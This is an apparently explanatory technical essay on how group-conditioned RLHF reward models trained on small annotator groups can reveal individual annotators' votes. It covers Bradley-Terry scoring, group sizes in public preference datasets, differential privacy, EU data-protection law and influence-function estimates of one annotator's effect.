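# Privacy risks of group-conditioned reward models trained on small annotator populations

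## How per-group reward models are built, and from how many people

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model bases its scores on choices made by people, known as annotators. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers, called a preference pair, and chooses one of the answers. This choice is called a vote.

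Most reward models pool the votes of all annotators. A group-conditioned reward model instead scores answers for a stated group, such as a nationality, religion or age band, so the same answer can score well for one group and badly for another. The privacy concern arises from group size, meaning the number of different annotators behind a group's scores. If a group has only five people, someone with access to the model might be able to infer one member's votes from the group's scores. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a group-conditioned reward model, so much of the case for concern is inferred from related systems and from the arithmetic of how votes become scores.

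### From votes to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A to some prompt, and r(B) for the score of answer B. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, note that this freedom exists separately for each group: without further assumptions, a score of 4 in one group and a score of 2 in another are not comparable.

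Training consists of finding scores that make the recorded votes probable. Each vote contributes a loss of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to bring down the average. A vote that agrees with a lead of 1 costs 0.31, while a vote against the same lead costs 1.31. The reward model itself is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of the next word.

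When n annotators vote on the same pair and k of them choose A, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A is k/n, which corresponds to a score gap of log(k/(n − k)). Three votes out of five give a gap of 0.41, and four out of five give 1.39. Five out of five give no finite gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only stopping training early or penalizing large scores limits it. A pair with a single vote is always unanimous, so it has no finite best-fitting gap either. Real models share their parameters across thousands of pairs and so miss many of these targets, but the loss still pushes them towards these values.

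### Ways of conditioning on a group

Developers build separate reward models for groups because pooling everyone's votes averages out the disagreements between them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled votes converges on an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. In their simulations, accuracy for the minority group fell as its share shrank.

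MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group. A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can split the votes by group and minimise the loss on each part. If the groups are unknown, the algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the model under which that person's votes, taken together, are most probable. It then refits each model on the votes of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The chatbot's training then maximises the reward of whichever group is currently worst off, hence the name.

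In the larger of their two experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, with 30 per group in the training data. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted all of them correctly. This is evidence that the sorting works when simulated annotators have clearly different tastes, but it isn't evidence about leakage, since the experiment involved no real person's votes. We can infer from the procedure, however, that learning an annotator's group reveals something about how that annotator voted, because votes decide membership.

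A developer can also train a single model and include the annotator's group in its input. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, and put a short line before each text giving the annotator's race, age, gender and education. The model predicted individual annotators' ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, not their choices between answers, so the findings apply to reward models only by analogy.

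The findings are still the closest direct evidence on what a group label does inside such a model. Adding the four attributes improved predictions for annotators who were in the training data, but using a unique ID number instead improved them much more. For annotators outside the training data, the attributes gave practically no gain over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the original improvement mainly to annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, so that their demographic label worked as an ID for one person.

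The remaining design adds group-specific parameters to a shared model. In SharedRep-RLHF, a frozen language model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, φ. A matrix B, fitted to the votes of all annotators, condenses that list into a small number K of shared features. Each group u has its own K weights, w_u, which are non-negative and sum to one, and the group's score for the answer is the inner product of φ with B·w_u. Only those K weights are specific to the group, whereas MaxMin-RLHF gives each group a complete reward model. In all three designs, including the one that puts a group label in the input, part of a group's score still depends on that group's own votes.

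Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid predefined groups, partly because very fine ones may not hold enough data for reliable training. They fit a small collection of reward functions so that, for each pair of answers, the proportion of functions that score an answer higher matches the proportion of annotators who favoured it. Their method needs no annotator identities, but it gives no scores for any named group, so a developer who has promised a community its own model cannot use it for that purpose.

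### How many people stand behind a group

Public datasets give an idea of how finely people are grouped. For PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited people around the world to talk to 21 language models and score the replies (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Community Alignment, from Zhang, Milli and colleagues' *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. DICES, from Lora Aroyo and colleagues' *DICES Dataset* (2023), has two parts, both containing ratings of whether a chatbot's conversation is safe. It has no votes in the sense used here, but researchers often use it to study how disagreement relates to demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues describe the smaller part, DICES-350. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human answers, describes the larger part, DICES-990.

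| Dataset | Annotators | What each one provides | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,396 | Scores for answers in their own conversations | 1, as a rule |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | The best of four answers | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
| DICES-350 | 104 after filtering | Safety ratings of conversations | About 103 |
| DICES-990 | 173 | Safety ratings of conversations | About 72 |

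Anyone can download PRISM and Community Alignment, so a reward model trained on them reveals little that isn't already public. Their group sizes are a rough guide to those a developer with confidential votes is likely to have.

PRISM's published counts cover the 1,500 people who completed its opening survey, including 104 who did not go on to the conversations. Grouping participants by even one attribute produces some small groups. The survey had 762 non-religious and 487 Christian participants, but only 31 Muslims and 12 Buddhists. Twenty-one participants were non-binary, and 8 described themselves as Indigenous. Grouping by country of birth produces some even smaller groups. Of the countries represented, 37 had five or fewer participants, and 23 of those had exactly one.

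Grouping people by two attributes at once makes the groups even smaller. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) tabulates PRISM's 1,500 participants by ethnicity and location, in broad categories such as "Asian" and "Northern Europe". The table gives percentages, which can be converted to head counts because 0.07% is one person. Excluding people who preferred not to answer, 38 combinations contain at least one person. Sixteen of these have five people or fewer, including six with only one, while the largest, white participants in northern Europe, has 361.

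A label like the one Orlikowski and colleagues used would divide participants into much smaller groups. PRISM records six age bands, three genders, eight ethnic categories and eight levels of education, which makes 1,152 possible combinations for 1,500 people. Because the sample leans towards young, white and educated participants, many combinations must be empty and a few will hold dozens of people. For the same reason, many of the occupied combinations probably hold one person each, though the published tables do not settle this.

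Kirk and colleagues warn that their data are too thin to test so many sparse combinations. In some countries they gave up balancing the sample by gender, because the recruitment platform had so few active participants there that doing so would have compromised privacy. Broader groups can have misleading names. In PRISM, 94% of the participants in the "Middle East" region come from Israel, so scores for that region would mostly reflect Israeli participants.

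Community Alignment is larger and more even. Its subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity has 2,215 annotators, or about 443 per country. Splitting each country by six age bands and two genders would leave about 37 people per group on average, and splitting further by four ethnic categories would leave about 9. These hypothetical divisions assume an even spread, and the smallest real groups would fall below the averages. DICES-990 balances its 173 annotators by gender across the United States and India, which gives about 43 for each combination of country and gender. Three age bands would reduce that to about 14. DICES-350 has 104 annotators in total.

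A small group of people can produce a large number of training examples. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. One comparison can also yield several preference pairs, because someone who picks the best of four answers implicitly prefers it to each of the other three. Verhoeven and colleagues obtained 57,900 pairs from PRISM's 27,200 turns of conversation. A group of five people can therefore supply several hundred training examples, and a developer who checks only the number of examples will not notice that the group is tiny.

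### One person's vote on a pair, or many

The size of a group determines how many people influence its scores overall, but fewer people may have contributed to a particular preference pair. The number per pair differs sharply between datasets.

In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models replied to the opening message, the participant rated each reply on a slider recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and the conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Nobody else rated those replies, so a pair from PRISM normally reflects one person's preference, however large that person's group is. Some topics overlap. Kirk and colleagues found one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists that included seven religious and seven irreligious participants, but people who asked the same question did not necessarily see the same answers.

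The prompts themselves can be revealing. The instructions asked each participant for two conversations about something personally important, two about something controversial and two on any subject. Kirk and colleagues list abortion, immigration, workplace disputes and intimate relationships among the topics. The slider also records how strongly someone preferred an answer, and Verhoeven and colleagues used the strength of that preference, as well as which answer was preferred, to train their PRISM reward models.

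Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment partly to supply what PRISM lacks. It has 2,582 sets of a prompt and four answers, each judged by at least ten people. These sets account for at least 25,820 of the 233,319 comparisons, or 11%. The dataset also includes conversations that annotators started themselves, and annotators wrote the prompts in the later turns of every conversation. Even a set with ten judges may have only one or two from a given minority, so overlap across the whole dataset does not guarantee overlap within a group.

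DICES-350 has 36,050 ratings of 350 conversations, or 103 per conversation, so almost every annotator rated every conversation. A group's result for any conversation is therefore a count over nearly all its members. This arrangement is the easiest to reason about, and the example below uses it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has 1,000 annotators each vote on the same 40 preference pairs, which gives 40,000 votes. Each annotator belongs to exactly one group. One group has 500 members, another has 5, and the other 495 annotators belong to groups that play no part in the example. The company trains a reward model for each group.

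Forty votes per person is realistic, since it lies between the medians for PRISM and Community Alignment. A group of five is also realistic, since 16 of PRISM's 38 combinations of ethnicity and location have five people or fewer. The main simplification is that everyone votes on the same pairs. The large group casts 20,000 votes in total, or 500 per pair, and the small group casts 200, or 5 per pair.

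Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt in which a user writes of struggling with a loss. Answer A offers religious comfort and answer B offers secular comfort. Suppose 300 of the 500 members of the large group choose A, as do 3 of the 5 members of the small group. Both shares are 60%, so a model that fits the pair exactly scores A 0.41 higher than B for either group. That lead doesn't reveal the group's size, but someone who sees the scores and knows the size can convert the lead back into a vote count, which for the small group is three identified or identifiable people against two.

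## Deciding what counts as revealing one person's opinion

A group-conditioned reward model is meant to reveal a group's preferences. A company that builds one for a religious minority, for example, wants the scores to show which answers that minority likes. So before anyone can test such a model for leaks, they need to separate what it reveals about the group from what it reveals about individual annotators.

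### Learning about a group and learning about a member

On the prompt about coping with a loss, 300 of the 500 people in the large group and 3 of the 5 in the small group chose religious comfort. Someone who learns the 60% figure can guess, with 60% confidence, that any given member would choose religious comfort. This is group inference, and the guess is just as good for members who never voted. Individual disclosure is narrower, since it covers only what someone could not have learned about an annotator had that annotator not taken part.

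One way to tell whether a result reveals one person's opinion or only the group's is to remove an annotator and see what changes. If 300 of 500 annotators choose religious comfort, removing one of the 300 lowers the share from 60% to 59.9%, so a guess about that person hardly changes. If three of five choose it, removing one of the three lowers the share from 60% to 50%, and removing one of the other two raises it to 75%. A statement about a group of five is therefore largely a statement about its members.

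Differential privacy, a guarantee that a result is almost equally likely with or without one protected unit, rests on the same comparison. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to single votes. The paper's method trains a chatbot directly on votes, without a separate reward model, but its privacy bound does not depend on that. If training protects each vote with a privacy budget of ε, seeing the result can multiply or divide an attacker's odds that an annotator chose answer A by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 60% confident that the annotator chose A ends up between 36% and 80% confident. With ε = 0.1, the range is 58% to 62%.

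The bound limits only what the vote itself adds to an attacker's knowledge, which Jiang and colleagues call "incremental leakage". The attacker's starting odds must therefore already include whatever the attacker could learn from the other votes. Suppose an outsider doesn't know what the large group thinks about some other pair, then learns from a well-protected model that about 450 of its 500 members chose A. The outsider's belief that any one member chose A rises from 50% to 90%, however small ε is. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the other 499 votes would have led to the same conclusion. Differential privacy does not prevent group inference, and a technique that did would also prevent the model from learning what the group prefers.

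### What an attacker might learn about one annotator

An attacker might learn that someone took part, which stored record is theirs, or how they voted. These disclosures require different protections, and any of them can happen without the others.

Taking part in a survey of chatbot answers is rarely sensitive, but it can be when the votes train a group-conditioned model, because each group has a label. Anyone who learns that a colleague's votes went into the scores for Buddhists also learns that the colleague told the company they were Buddhist.

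Attackers usually find someone's record by matching it to what they already know about that person. Companies tend to store votes under code numbers, so a leaked file for the small group would show five rows of 40 votes and no names. An attacker who knows a few of one member's votes can look for the row that fits. Three known votes can be enough, since three choices between A and B have eight possible patterns and there are only five rows to tell apart. The attacker can then read the other 37 votes. A reward model doesn't normally contain such rows, but a model that takes an annotator's ID as input comes close to containing them, as does one whose demographic label fits only one person.

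Learning which of two answers someone preferred is label inference. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from membership inference, and assume an attacker who already knows the prompt and both answers and wants only the person's choice. Their method protects only that choice, and they warn that it is not enough when the prompts themselves are sensitive. That warning applies to the personal prompts that PRISM's participants wrote.

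### Who might look, and what they might hold

An outsider may know the size of a group but not who is in it. A colleague, such as someone who recruited the annotators or handled their payments, may know all five names without having seen any votes. Another member of the group knows their own vote and may well know who the other members are. People inside the project are therefore better placed than strangers to work out one person's opinion, although companies often expect privacy attacks to come from outside.

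What these people can do also depends on their access. An attacker who can see the scores can submit a known prompt with its two answers, name the group and subtract one score from the other. If the company shows only which answer scored higher, the attacker learns which way the majority leaned but not by how much.

Someone who holds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can compute any number of scores without the company noticing. They can also inspect any parameters specific to the group. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who can see copies of the model saved during training as well as the finished one. Comparing an early copy with a late one might show which pairs the model fitted last, though for reward models this is conjecture.

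A chatbot trained on the scores seems much safer, because its users see only text. It can't contain more information about the votes than it received from the scores, and if the scores carry a differential privacy guarantee, so does anything computed from them alone. But the chatbot is not always a weak form of access. Jiang and colleagues restate a known result about a chatbot that training has pushed as far as possible towards high scores, subject to a penalty β for drifting from the original model. For such a chatbot,

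r(A) − r(B) = β · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))],

where π(A) is the probability that the trained chatbot writes answer A and π₀(A) is the probability under the original model. With β = 0.5, a score gap of 1.39 makes the odds of A against B 16 times what they were. An attacker who can read the probabilities from both models, and knows β, could use the equation to recover the gap. Real training stops short of this ideal point, and a chatbot trained on several groups' scores mixes them together. A person who can only read the chatbot's replies would have to estimate the probabilities from a great many of them.

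### What five votes give away

Suppose on another of the 40 pairs, four members of the small group chose A and one chose B. If the model fits the group exactly, A's reward exceeds B's by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and anyone who knows the group size can calculate from this difference that four members chose A.

People learn different things from the count depending on what they already know. An outsider who doesn't know the members' names learns how the group voted but can't link a vote to anyone. The member who chose B can subtract their own vote and learn that the other four all chose A. Each of those four learns only that one other member chose B. When the vote on a pair is unanimous, anyone who knows who took part learns how everyone voted.

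The table below shows what people can infer from the split if they know the five names but have no other way to tell the members apart. Each percentage is the chance that a given member, other than the person looking, chose the majority's answer.

| Who looks | 5 to 0 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who did not vote | Certain | 80% | 60% |
| Member who voted with the majority | Certain | 75% | 50% |
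| Member who voted with the minority | Does not arise | Certain | 75% |

Members can also combine what they know. If the two people in the minority of a 3 to 2 split tell each other how they voted, they can work out the other three votes.

Unanimity can be common in a group this small. If each member independently has a probability p of choosing A, the chance that all five agree is p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵. This is 6% for an evenly divisive pair (p = 0.5), 33% for p = 0.8, and 59% for p = 0.9. If p were 0.8 for all 40 pairs, about 13 would be unanimous. Each member would learn all four of the others' votes on about 16 pairs, because this happens whenever the other four agree, whatever the member's own vote. In the large group, even with p = 0.9, the chance of a unanimous pair is about 1 in 10²³.

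Real votes are not independent in this way. Developers build a separate model for a group because its members share tastes, and the more the members agree, the more often a score reveals every member's opinion.

### How much depends on an exact fit

All of this assumes that the gap for a pair matches the group's votes on it. In a small group, the attacker doesn't need a perfect match, because only a few counts are possible. With five people, any gap between 0.85 and 2.20 rounds to four votes for A, and anything higher rounds to five. In the large group, the gaps for 300 and 301 votes differ by less than 0.01, so a tiny error hides the exact count.

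Larger errors are still plausible, because votes on similar pairs also affect a score. Early stopping or a penalty on large scores can make a unanimous pair look like a 4 to 1 split and a 4 to 1 split look like 3 to 2. If the scores are rescaled after training, the attacker can't do the conversion without knowing the scale.

How closely a reward model can fit a group's votes also depends on its design. A complete reward model for each group has far more parameters than the small group has votes, so it can fit all 40 pairs. In SharedRep-RLHF with four shared features, a group has only three weights free to vary. These can't match 40 separate gaps, although the group's votes also have some effect on the shared features.

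An attacker also has to allow for what the model would have predicted without the group's votes. A language model trained on a lot of text about bereavement might favour religious comfort for a religious group somewhat anyway, so a gap of 1.39 is evidence for four votes, but not proof. The attacker must also know that all five members judged the pair. With data like PRISM's, where a pair normally has one judge, there is no split to reconstruct, and a large gap points towards that one person's choice. The unanimity and insider cases therefore show what a model would reveal if it fitted the votes closely, but they don't establish that existing models do.

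### Votes as personal data in European law

Developers can use the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an outside standard for what counts as a leak. It applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An annotator's vote is therefore personal data if it relates to the annotator and someone can identify them.

*Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) concerned a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that his answers were personal data, and that personal data can include opinions and assessments as well as facts. It added that an examiner's comments relate to the examiner as well as to the candidate. An annotator is in much the same position as the examiner, since both record a judgement on an answer that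 somebody or something else produced.

The CJEU also contrasted an exam, which measures one person, with a representative survey, which seeks information "independent of that person". The CJEU's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) made it harder for a company to argue that its annotators are more like survey respondents because it wants to know about the group. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers, and kept the key linking the codes to people. The Court found that personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them, so a regulator need not examine their content, purpose and effect to establish the link.

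A vote for religious over secular comfort looks like an opinion in this sense, more so than a vote on which of two answers correctly adds up a column of numbers. Neither case involved AI training, so applying them to votes requires a fairly small inference.

The CJEU took a more flexible view of identifiability. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could trace who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it could neither undo the coding nor identify a comment's writer by cross-checking other information. When someone receiving data has reasonable means of identifying the people in them, the data count as personal for that recipient and, indirectly, for whoever supplied them. A contractor who trains a reward model on coded votes might therefore not be handling personal data, while a colleague with a list of the five members would be.

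This flexibility doesn't relieve the company of its duty to inform annotators. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), that duty depends on whether an organisation can identify people when it collects their data. The company must therefore tell annotators who will receive their votes, even if the recipients could never work out whose votes they are.

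Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data that reveal, among other things, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A group label can fall under this article before anyone has voted. A vote may too, although an atheist might choose a response that offers religious comfort because it suits the person asking. Jiang and colleagues point out more generally that choices on politically or ethically charged prompts can expose someone's beliefs or group membership.

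A few sensitive votes can affect the whole dataset. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities (EDPB), repeats an earlier court ruling on mixed data. If an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the entire set unless an exception applies. A company can probably separate 40 known pairs in advance, but it would find that harder with conversations that annotators start themselves.

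### When a model counts as anonymous

Even if the votes are personal data, the trained model might not be. The EDPB's opinion covers this question for AI models in general and guides the national authorities that decide individual cases. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant "for any data subject". The assessment must consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The opinion gives no numerical threshold, so a developer can't translate "insignificant" into a value of ε.

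The words "any data subject" matter for small groups because a company can't point to a low average risk across 1,000 annotators if five of them are exposed. The EDPB also accepts that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate, because they result from statistical inference. A guess about a named annotator's vote, made with 80% confidence, could therefore count even when it is wrong. However, the test covers only people whose data went into training, so it doesn't cover a guess about a group member who never voted. This roughly matches the distinction between individual disclosure and group inference.

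The board adds that a model designed to provide information about particular people in its training data, such as one trained to imitate an individual's voice, can't be anonymous. A reward model for a group of one seems to fit that description, because its purpose is to score answers as that person would. A developer who used country of birth as the group label on data like PRISM's could produce such models unintentionally.

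To assess a claim of anonymity, authorities also consider whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. The EDPB expects companies to consider the different kinds of people who might gain access and what extra information each could have. It suggests that a model open only to employees may need different testing from a public one, since fewer people can attack it, and in fewer ways. With a small group of annotators, though, restricting access to employees may still leave the best-informed potential attackers, such as a colleague who knows every annotator's name.

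If the exact-fit assumption held, the small group's model would almost certainly fail this test for anyone who could query its scores and obtain the names. With a looser fit, the result would depend on how much the scores improved a guess about a member. An untested assertion that the scores are "only aggregates" would be a weak defence. The EDPB considers that an authority could find the company in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance if the documents don't allow the authority to confirm that effective measures were in place.

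### Changes under discussion in 2026

These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package often called the Data Omnibus. The proposal would have made whether data count as personal depend on who holds them, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. They argued in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow what counts as personal data.

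The member states have since taken a similar position. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, where their governments meet, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Tomas Rudl, 2026) notes that the position would also make it easier to use personal data for AI training. Neither change was law yet, because the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Easier access to training data would affect whether a company may use the votes, but it would not affect whether the company's model reveals them.

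The EDPB is also preparing new guidelines on anonymisation, and took comments on a draft until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use, as Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'*. If the final version keeps this approach, a company would have to assess the status of the small group's scores separately for each recipient. A score gap from which a stranger could learn nothing could be personal data when held by the member who cast the only dissenting vote.

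## Measuring how much one annotator shapes a small group's model

Recounting a group's votes without one member shows how much that person influenced the result for a single pair. Measuring one person's influence on a reward model is harder, because the model's parameters combine evidence from many votes. The developer can retrain the model without that person's votes and compare the scores, or estimate the difference with a statistical formula. By either method, an annotator in a group of five has roughly 100 times the influence of an annotator in a group of 500.

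### Removing one vote on one pair

Suppose n people vote between answers A and B, and a share p of them choose A. Removing someone who chose B raises A's share by p/(n − 1), and removing someone who chose A lowers it by (1 − p)/(n − 1).

When 80% of a group agrees, removing one dissenter raises the majority's share by 0.8/(n − 1), where n is the size of the group. This is 0.2 for 5 people and 0.0016 for 500. Removing a majority member lowers the share by 0.05 for 5 people and 0.0004 for 500. At this level of agreement, removing a dissenter changes the share four times as much as removing a majority member, whatever the size of the group.

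### A formula for any score

Training ideally ends when no small change to the parameters would reduce the average loss. At that point the votes still pull on the parameters, but their pulls cancel out. If one vote disappears, the parameters shift until the remaining pulls cancel again. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a method from robust statistics into machine learning that estimates this shift without retraining. For a model trained on n votes, removing one vote changes a score s by about

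(1/n) · ∇s · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ∇ℓ is the gradient of the removed vote's loss, which measures how hard that vote was pulling on each parameter. It is small if the model already predicted the vote and large if the vote went against the prediction.
- H is the average curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the votes hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is the equivalent of dividing by it when there are many parameters.
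- ∇s measures how much the score changes when each parameter changes.
- 1/n is the weight of one vote in the average.

At the end of training, the gradients of all n losses add up to zero, so without the removed vote the remaining gradients add up to −∇ℓ. Moving the parameters by a small amount δ changes that sum by about nHδ. The sum returns to zero when δ = (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ, and multiplying δ by ∇s gives the change in the score.

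A single pair is a useful check because the exact answer is known. The only parameter is the gap between the two scores, so ∇s is 1. The gradient is p for a vote for B and −(1 − p) for a vote for A, and the curvature is p(1 − p). The formula predicts that removing a vote for B widens the gap by 1/(n(1 − p)) and removing a vote for A narrows it by 1/(np). The table compares these predictions with a recount, again with 80% agreement.

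| Vote removed | Group size | Estimated change in gap | Exact change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| For B (dissenter) | 5 | +1.00 | No finite value |
| For B (dissenter) | 500 | +0.0100 | +0.0101 |
| For A (majority) | 5 | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| For A (majority) | 500 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |

The estimate is almost exact for the large group but too low for the small one. Without its dissenter, the small group is unanimous, so the best-fitting gap has no limit. Penalizing large scores makes the comparison more realistic. If the developer adds a quarter of the squared gap to the total loss, removing the dissenter widens the small group's gap from 0.90 to 1.48. The penalty barely affects the large group, whose gap widens by 0.01 when one dissenter is removed.

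Koh and Liang point out that the loss gradient ∇ℓ gives more influence to records the model predicts badly, so outliers can dominate the parameters. In a group-conditioned model, the outlier may be the one member of a religious minority who disagrees with the others in the group. That person may have the most reason to want the vote kept private.

A few real votes can change a ranking even in a large dataset. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. Removing two votes swapped the chatbots in first and second place. In those votes, the second-place chatbot had lost to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th.

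This model scores each chatbot rather than individual answers, and finding the two votes required access to every vote. The search also succeeded partly because the leaders' scores were close. Still, it shows a weakness in releasing only the name of the preferred answer, because one person can decide which name appears when a pair is nearly tied, even in a group of 500.

### Why a group's own parameters raise the stakes

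In the invented example, the company has 40,000 votes in total. If all the groups shared every parameter, n would be 40,000 and a single vote would hardly matter. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) shows why this changes when a group has its own parameters. The paper derives the result to explain its membership inference experiments on classifiers, but the algebra applies to any smooth loss, including the one for votes.

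The curvature H is an average over all the votes, so the small group's 200 votes contribute 200/40,000, or 1/200, of it. If a parameter affects only that group's scores, nobody else's votes hold it in place. Its curvature is then only 1/200 of what it would be in a model trained on the group alone. Dividing by that smaller curvature makes the effect 200 times larger, which turns the original factor of 1/40,000 into 1/200. The change in score is now about

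(1/n) · ∇s · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ,

where n is the group's own number of votes and H is the average curvature over those votes. Suleymanov and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign to Koh and Liang's, which makes no difference to its size.

The result depends on separating one group's curvature from another's. Suleymanov and colleagues list three conditions, any one of which is enough: the groups' data look different, some parameters specialise in one group, or the model's decisions near a group depend mostly on that group's records. They consider these conditions realistic for the data they studied, where attributes such as race often correlate with other features. Preference data may differ because two groups can vote on the same pairs.

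How far the result applies to a reward model therefore depends on the design:

- **Separate models.** Each group has its own parameters, so the condition holds exactly. If the developer starts from a shared language model, the starting point doesn't depend on the group's votes and doesn't dilute them.
- **A group label in the input.** Training determines how far the label separates the groups. If the model ignores it, one vote has a weight of about 1/40,000. If the model treats the groups as unrelated, the weight is close to 1/200.
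- **A few group-specific weights.** In SharedRep-RLHF, a vote has a weight of about 1/200 in its group's own weights and about 1/40,000 in the features that all groups share. The small group's handful of weights can therefore be very sensitive to one member, even though they are too few to record all of that member's votes.

The formula also assumes that groups stay fixed. When MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups itself, removing one annotator might move another to a different group. A score could then change by far more than the formula predicts.

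### From votes to people

When an annotator asks to be left out, all their votes are removed, so a developer needs to measure the combined effect of those votes. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, note that the estimated effect of several records on a prediction is the sum of their individual estimated effects. The developer can therefore estimate the effect of each vote and add together those from the same person.

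Each member of the small group supplies 40 of its 200 votes. If all 40 move a score in the same direction by the same amount, their combined weight is 40/200, or 1/5. In the large group, one member's 40 votes have a combined weight of 40/20,000, or 1/500. The number of votes per person cancels out, so collecting more votes from the same five people doesn't reduce any one person's influence.

A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately gives the same figure for a different reason. Only one of a member's 40 votes affects a given pair, but that pair has only five votes in total. With data like PRISM's, where a pair normally has a single judge, such a model would give that judge's vote a weight of 1.

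These figures assume that everyone contributes equally. If one member of the group cast 120 of the 200 votes and the others cast 20 each, that member would supply 60% of the data. But a member's share of the votes is only a rough guide to their influence on the model. Koh and colleagues studied MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs written with the help of paid online workers. One worker had written about 35,000 of the 392,702 examples, but the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's effect on the model's accuracy.

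Removing one of a group's five members takes away 20% of its data, a big change for a formula designed for small ones. Koh and colleagues tested the formula on simple classifiers by removing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The estimates ranked the removals in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 across five datasets, but usually understated the size of the effect. The researchers also built artificial cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign, so a low estimate does not guarantee safety.

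For identical records, they derive a correction that divides the estimate by one minus the removed records' share of the total curvature. If the five members contribute equally and there is no penalty, each has a share of 1/5, and the correction multiplies the estimate by 1.25. For one member of 500, the multiplier is only 1.002. For a group of one, the divisor is zero because no other votes remain to determine the parameters.

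### How well this works for large reward models

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Reward models built from language models meet neither condition. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) reports that influence estimates for neural networks often differ substantially from the effect of removing a record and retraining, but argues that they can still identify influential or mislabelled examples.

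Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the formula to a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. Using 15,000 training examples, they reversed 6.56% of the votes to favour longer answers in one experiment and 4.17% to favour flattering answers in another. The influence estimates found the reversed votes better than GPT-4o or standard outlier-detection methods did. This is direct evidence that a developer can use the formula to rank votes in a modern reward model. But the model was not conditioned on groups, and finding reversed votes is easier than predicting exactly how far a score will move.

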